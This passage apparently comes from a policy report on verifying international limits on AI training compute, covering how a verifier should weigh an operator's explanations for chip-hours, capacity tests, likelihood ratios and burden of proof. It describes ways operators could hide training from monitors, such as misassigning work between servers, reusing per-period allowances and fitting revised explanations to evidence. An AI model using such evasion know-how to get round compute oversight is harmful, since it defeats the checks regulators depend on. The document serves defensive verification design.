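Some idleness is unavoidable, and the verifier can estimate how much. At Meta's published rate of interruptions, the invented cluster would have about 14 a day. Even if each one took a server out of service for a week of repairs, the operator could replace the broken chips with about 800 spares. Those spares would account for 1.7 million chip-hours over the period, a small part of the entry.

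Late installation could explain all of the idle time. If a quarter of the chips started running 50 days into the period, they would account for 15 million idle chip-hours. The operator should then have delivery notes, power connection records and acceptance test results, and its electricity use should jump around day 50.

Demand also comes in bursts. Researchers may use many chips at once and then stop to study the results, as The Information describes. In Lei and colleagues' university data, chips serving live requests were waiting 61% of the time that a program was loaded. When they replayed requests from commercial services, this share ranged from 14% to 76%. An operator that keeps enough chips for its busiest hour will have spare chips at night, and its idle time should follow that daily pattern.

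Leaving powered chips idle is expensive, though. 龙's report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, put the rental price of an Nvidia B200 in October 2026 at $6.01 an hour, about 40% above its January low. At that price, the invented operator gave up $91 million in rent, or $30 million at the $2 an hour its own customers pay. This doesn't apply to chips without electricity, because nobody can rent them.

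A restriction on training changes these incentives. An honest operator might have more idle chips for a while, because its researchers have less permitted work and finding customers for the capacity takes time. A dishonest operator would also report more idle chips, because that claim requires forging the fewest documents. Even if the chips really are idle, the operator could use them to start a large training run as soon as the restriction ended.

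A verifier should compare the operator's idle share with its own share before the restriction, which is a better benchmark than another company's figure. Suppose the share rose from 4% to 14% in the first month of the restriction while the operator was still buying chips. The purchases might have an innocent explanation, since the chips might have been ordered before the restriction or be more efficient than the old ones. But the operator should be able to identify the idle servers and explain why it didn't rent them out. If it doesn't expect to need them for months, it would lose little by letting inspectors seal them.

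## When a verifier should accept or reject an explanation

Seals can keep idle chips idle from now on, but a verifier mostly has to judge explanations for work that is already over. When the verifier accepts an explanation, it subtracts the chip-hours explained from the 94.1 million that the hypothetical operator has to account for. Otherwise, those hours remain unexplained. Rejecting an explanation does not amount to finding a violation, since an operator may give a false account of legal work.

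The weaknesses of the individual claims suggest four conditions for acceptance:

1. The rule defined the category before the work took place.
2. The records date from the time of the work.
3. At least one source of evidence lies outside the operator's control.
4. All the explanations together fit within the cluster's capacity, and the part that nobody has confirmed is too small for a violation.

Honest operators will sometimes fail these conditions, so a verifier needs to know when to make exceptions.

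### Definitions, records and outside sources

Rules need to define each category in advance because the same measurement can mean different things under different rules. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), which is about AI-written text in academic publishing, gives a parallel case in which signs that a model drafted a text are decisive in a closed-book exam but mean very little in a marketing document. If a rule leaves "research" undefined, the operator can choose a definition that fits whatever the sensors recorded.

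The definition should also refer to things that leave evidence. Harack and colleagues don't consider agreements that are only about intent, because nobody can verify them. "Training whose parameters were not used in any later model" is therefore a usable category, but "exploratory work" is not.

AI changes faster than rules do, so an honest operator will sometimes do work that no category covers. Calling its explanation false would be unfair. The verifier could provisionally count those hours as training while the two sides agree on a definition for future work. This would affect the operator only if it is close to the threshold.

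Missing records are a more common problem. A new company may have set up its logging badly, disks may fail, and some companies promise customers not to keep their data. Cost is a weak explanation, because Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference. For private data, they suggest that large customers could keep their own logs, or that the verifier could use fingerprints of the data to choose a random sample, and the operator could store only that sample.

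When records are missing, the verifier should ask how often honest operators lose records of that kind. A log missing for one random week is ordinary, but logs missing for exactly the weeks with the largest discrepancy are suspicious. A rule could give new operators one or two reporting periods to fix their logging, with the verifier relying more on meters and bills until then.

States with real secrets raise the hardest objection, which is that the outside source may belong to a rival. Harack and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose his security services to foreign enemies. A state can therefore refuse for reasons other than hiding a violation. Yet Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a state that won't cooperate can be presumed guilty.

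The verifier can separate these cases to some extent by offering a choice of sources, starting with the least revealing. Seals, power meters and fingerprints of a cluster's traffic all reveal much less than code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect such fingerprints without any processor that both sides have to trust. An operator may refuse one source to protect a secret, but refusing all of them is much harder to excuse.

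Some work has no customer or supplier who could confirm it. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, where they could check declarations about their own work. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the operator couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees are still less independent than a meter, because they may be loyal or afraid.

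### The joint capacity test

The argument that too few unconfirmed chip-hours remain for a violation, which Scher and Thiergart describe, comes down to a subtraction:

hours to confirm > unexplained hours − hours that a violation would need

For a separate hidden run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization, this is 94.1 − 69.4 = 24.7 million, which can come from any of the operator's entries. The figure is higher if the hidden work ran at 50% utilization or extended the declared run.

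| Possible violation | Chip-hours needed (millions) | Chip-hours to confirm (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model, hidden work at 40% utilization | 69.4 | More than 24.7 |
| Separate model, hidden work at 50% | 55.6 | More than 38.5 |
| Declared model trained further, hidden work at 40% | 55.5 | More than 38.6 |
| Declared model trained further, hidden work at 50% | 44.4 | More than 49.7 |

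The verifier doesn't know which violation it is looking for, so it should use the strictest row it can't rule out. Suppose it confirms the experiments, the scientific computing, the idle time and 15 million chip-hours of customer inference. These total 49.1 million chip-hours, which is enough for every row except the last, where it is 0.6 million short.

Replaying part of the failed run confirms how much computation it did, but not how many chip-hours it used. The run's 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP would take 10 million chip-hours at 40% utilization but only 8 million at 50%, which would leave 2 million for other work. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest converting confirmed computation into hours at a deliberately high utilization. At 50%, the verifier would credit the operator with 8 million chip-hours, which is still more than enough to close the gap if the other entries are accepted in full.

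The same caution applies to every entry that the verifier confirms by counting computation, so it can hurt honest operators. If the invented operator really ran at 40% utilization and the verifier assumed 50%, perfect records would account for only 80% of its 92.9 million working chip-hours. At 50%, the remaining 18.6 million could hold 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too little for a violation even when added to the declared run. But Baker and colleagues say that utilization can reach about 90% for some work. If the verifier assumed 90%, the unexplained hours could hold 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and an operator with perfect records would fail the test. It could pass only if the verifier assumed about 64% or less.

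Assuming 50% efficiency therefore seems about right for this cluster, and Baker and colleagues say that training runs commonly achieve it. They also suggest helping operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation.

A verifier who counts operations instead of hours can't tell hidden work from the calculations that chips often repeat to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, this repetition means that a declared run of 10^25 FLOP takes 1.5 × 10^25. One remedy is to limit how many operations a chip may perform for each one the model needs, though this would make training less efficient.

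Explanations that are each believable can also be suspicious when taken together. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the readings from one server fit either 100 units of work A or 200 of work B, and those from a second server fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could hide half of its work by claiming 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, when it actually did 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. The verifier should ask why the operator would give each server the work it does less efficiently.

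The test also has to cover chips the operator rents elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers add up each customer's compute and share the results.

### How much one piece of evidence should count

Evidence supports an explanation only if it is more probable when the explanation is true than when the operator has committed a violation. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

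likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the explanation is true / probability of the evidence if there was a violation

The verifier multiplies its earlier odds by this ratio. Suppose it starts out 80% confident that the chips were doing inference rather than hidden training, or odds of 4 to 1. All the percentages in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if there was a violation | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterward |
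|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log with the label "customer-serving" | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 81% |
| The same log, with a fingerprint sent every night | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 90% |
| Inference pattern on a sensor that the verifier controls | 95% | 5% | 19 | 99% |

The routine log adds little evidence because an operator hiding a training run would write the same label as an honest one. The nightly fingerprint makes the log more useful because the operator can't rewrite the log later. The sensor reading is the strongest evidence because the operator can't simply type it in. If the sensor recorded a training pattern instead, the likelihood ratio would be 1/19 and the verifier's confidence in the operator's explanation would fall to 17%.

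The ratio also depends on which violation the verifier suspects. If the suspicion is that the chips were generating training data that the operator should have counted, the sensor would record inference whether or not the operator's explanation was true. Its ratio would then be about 1, so even an expensive sensor would do little to help the verifier decide whether to accept the explanation.

Forensic scientists use the same ratio. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) quotes a guideline for European forensic laboratories, under which experts can't properly evaluate a finding if they don't know enough to assign a ratio. By that standard, a verifier who has no idea how often a cheat's log looks normal shouldn't cite a normal log as support for an explanation.

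*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Lund and Iyer, 2017) objects to having an expert supply a single ratio for someone else to use. It argues that Bayesian reasoning applies to a person's own decisions, so the decision-maker need not share the expert's assumptions, and that the ratio needs a statement of its uncertainty. This objection is serious when two rival governments have to read the same report. If a cheat could fool the sensor 1% of the time, the ratio would be 95 and the verifier's confidence would rise to 99.7%. If a cheat could fool it 20% of the time, the ratio would be 4.75 and the confidence 95%. An inspector should report the whole range and the assumptions behind each end.

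An untested sensor deserves much less weight. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) gives an example in which the recipient has no test results on an expert's reliability and assigns the expert's conclusion a likelihood ratio of only 2. Evidence with that ratio would raise the verifier's confidence from 80% to 89%. Testing sensors on a real cluster, with both honest and disguised work, could therefore be more useful than buying more untested ones.

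The initial 80% is also a guess. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017), which models arms-control inspections, notes that data for such starting probabilities are hard to find. A suspicious government might start at 50%. The sensor reading would raise that to 95%, close to the other verifier's 99%, but the routine log would instead raise it to only 51%. So strong evidence can bring two governments close to agreement even when they start far apart.

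### Who has to prove the claim

Harack and colleagues point out that it is usually much easier to prove that something exists than that it doesn't. An operator can demonstrate that it did one training run, but it can't directly demonstrate that it never did another. One side therefore has to bear the burden of proof for the hours about which neither can prove anything.

| Arrangement | Treatment of unconfirmed hours | Result if the invented operator confirms nothing |
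|---|---|---|
| Presumption of training | They count as training | Up to 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP, so the verifier presumes a violation |
| Presumption of compliance | They count as permitted work | 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as declared |
| Tolerated unexplained share | They don't matter up to a limit | The operator has to explain everything above the limit |

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes what amounts to a presumption of training, under which the verifier has to check that no compute above a threshold was used for a violation. The argument for this presumption is that the operator has the records and can produce them more easily than anyone else. But it is harsh on operators with poor records, and it lets a verifier keep demanding more confidential information.

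A presumption of compliance protects those operators, but they also benefit from it when they lose evidence. The hypothetical operator could delete its logs and leave the verifier to prove what 94.1 million chip-hours were used for. The presumption makes more sense for small clusters, or within a country where investigators can seize documents and question staff under oath.

If the verifier tolerates a set share of unexplained chip-hours, the two sides can avoid arguing over hours that couldn't change the result. Under the strictest row of the capacity test, the hypothetical operator could leave up to 44.4 million chip-hours unexplained, or 41% of the cluster's total. If the verifier halved the threshold to allow for hidden chips elsewhere, that limit would fall to 16.7 million, or 15%. The 6% audit error that Dean and Larsen hope for would be well within the lower limit.

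However, the allowance must not reset every period. If an operator used 16.7 million unexplained chip-hours every 90 days to continue training its declared model at 50% utilization, the model's training compute would pass 10^26 FLOP after about 240 days without the operator ever exceeding the allowance. The verifier should carry unexplained hours forward until someone explains them or the model they could have trained is too old to matter.

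A limit smaller than the measurement error is also of little use. Suppose a verifier has a trusted power meter, reruns the declared work, knows the chips' clock speed and can assume that hidden training uses 16-bit numbers. The measurements in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* imply that it still couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 23% of peak capacity. On the invented cluster, that would be about 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than enough to take the declared model past the threshold. The bound falls to 3%, or about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, if the hidden work resembles one of the study's two language-model workloads and a trusted sensor measures the chips' overhead power directly.

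*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes applying the tolerance to unexplained information leaving a cluster instead of to chip-hours. All traffic would pass through the verifier's device, and the operator would have to show that permitted work predicts randomly chosen outputs. The better the prediction, the less room to smuggle out the results of hidden work. This is attractive because a secret model is of limited use if it can't leave the cluster, though its owner could still use it inside.

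Measurement can't determine how much uncertainty a verifier should tolerate. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

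For a cluster as large as the hypothetical one, the verifier should probably presume that unconfirmed hours were spent on training, but tolerate as many of them as the capacity test allows. The operator would have to confirm enough hours to make a violation impossible, and could keep the rest secret.

### False accusations and missed violations

A verifier that wrongly rejects an explanation may force an honest operator to reveal trade secrets to clear itself, and other operators will cooperate less the next time. If the verifier misses a violation, nobody examines the resulting model, and the parties that followed the rule are at a disadvantage. A missed violation is also harder to reverse, because nobody can recall a model once copies exist, while more evidence can later correct a false accusation.

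*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* says that frequent false accusations could also end the agreement. It cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

If the two sides could agree on how bad each error is, the standard of proof would follow. The verifier should accept an explanation when:

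probability of a violation < cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation)

Suppose missing a violation would be nine times as harmful as rejecting a true explanation. The verifier should then accept an explanation only if the probability of a violation is below 10%. In the earlier example, the sensor reading would be enough and the routine log wouldn't. The log with nightly fingerprints would barely pass, at 9.5%, so a slightly different initial guess would change the decision. Governments are unlikely to agree on the ratio of nine, but they should at least notice when a decision depends on it.

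A verifier can also answer "insufficient evidence." *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* argues that where violations are rare, a procedure that allows this answer is better than one that always guesses, because most guesses of guilt will be wrong and each wrong one harms an innocent person. The same is true when judging operators, provided that the verifier then investigates further. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification, then taking more samples at the suspicious site, and then using more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. They compare the second step to the way nuclear inspectors may retake a facility's whole physical inventory after an ambiguous finding.

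An investigation needs a deadline, because a hidden run may continue while the case is open. At 50% utilization, the whole hypothetical cluster could train a new model to 10^26 FLOP in 46 days, or bring the declared model to that total in 37 days. If the investigation will take longer, the verifier needs seals or meters on the disputed chips until it ends.

### When the explanation changes

Honest operators may change their explanation because the first answer came from a lawyer who had never seen the scheduler log, or because a large company needed weeks to combine the records of several teams. Consistency doesn't prove honesty, since Soviet officials gave the same false explanation of the Krasnoyarsk radar for years.

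When an operator changes its explanation, the timing and the reason for the change matter. Suppose an operator says that all 50 million of its inference chip-hours went to customers. The verifier finds bills for only 15 million, and the operator then says that the other 35 million produced training data. The operator already knew what the bills showed and could fit its new explanation to them, so they can't count as evidence for it. The verifier needs evidence that the operator couldn't have taken into account, such as the stored text, checked against fingerprints made at the time of the work.

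An operator that can keep trying will often find an explanation that fits. Suppose an honest account would fit the evidence 95% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. For a single explanation, the likelihood ratio is 3.2. If a dishonest operator can try five independent ones, the chance that at least one fits is:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

The ratio falls to about 1.1, so the fit provides almost no evidence. The verifier should therefore keep a dated copy of every version of the explanation and consider all the failed versions when assessing the last one.

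A correction is more believable if it hurts the operator. For example, moving 35 million chip-hours from customer inference to data generation would raise the declared model's total from 2 × 10^25 to 7.04 × 10^25 FLOP under the European Commission's counting rule, if the data was private. An operator would be unlikely to invent this correction unless it was hiding something worse. That is possible here, because the new total is still below 10^26 FLOP, and an operator that had used those hours to train the model directly might prefer to claim it had generated data.

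Every revision also changes the joint test. If the operator adds 5 million chip-hours to its idle time, it has to take them from another entry, and the verifier should ask what was wrong with the earlier figure. A rule could let the operator correct entries freely for, say, 30 days after each declaration. After that, the operator would have to show records from the time of the work for any hours it wanted to move. The verifier would treat those hours as unexplained until it had checked the records.
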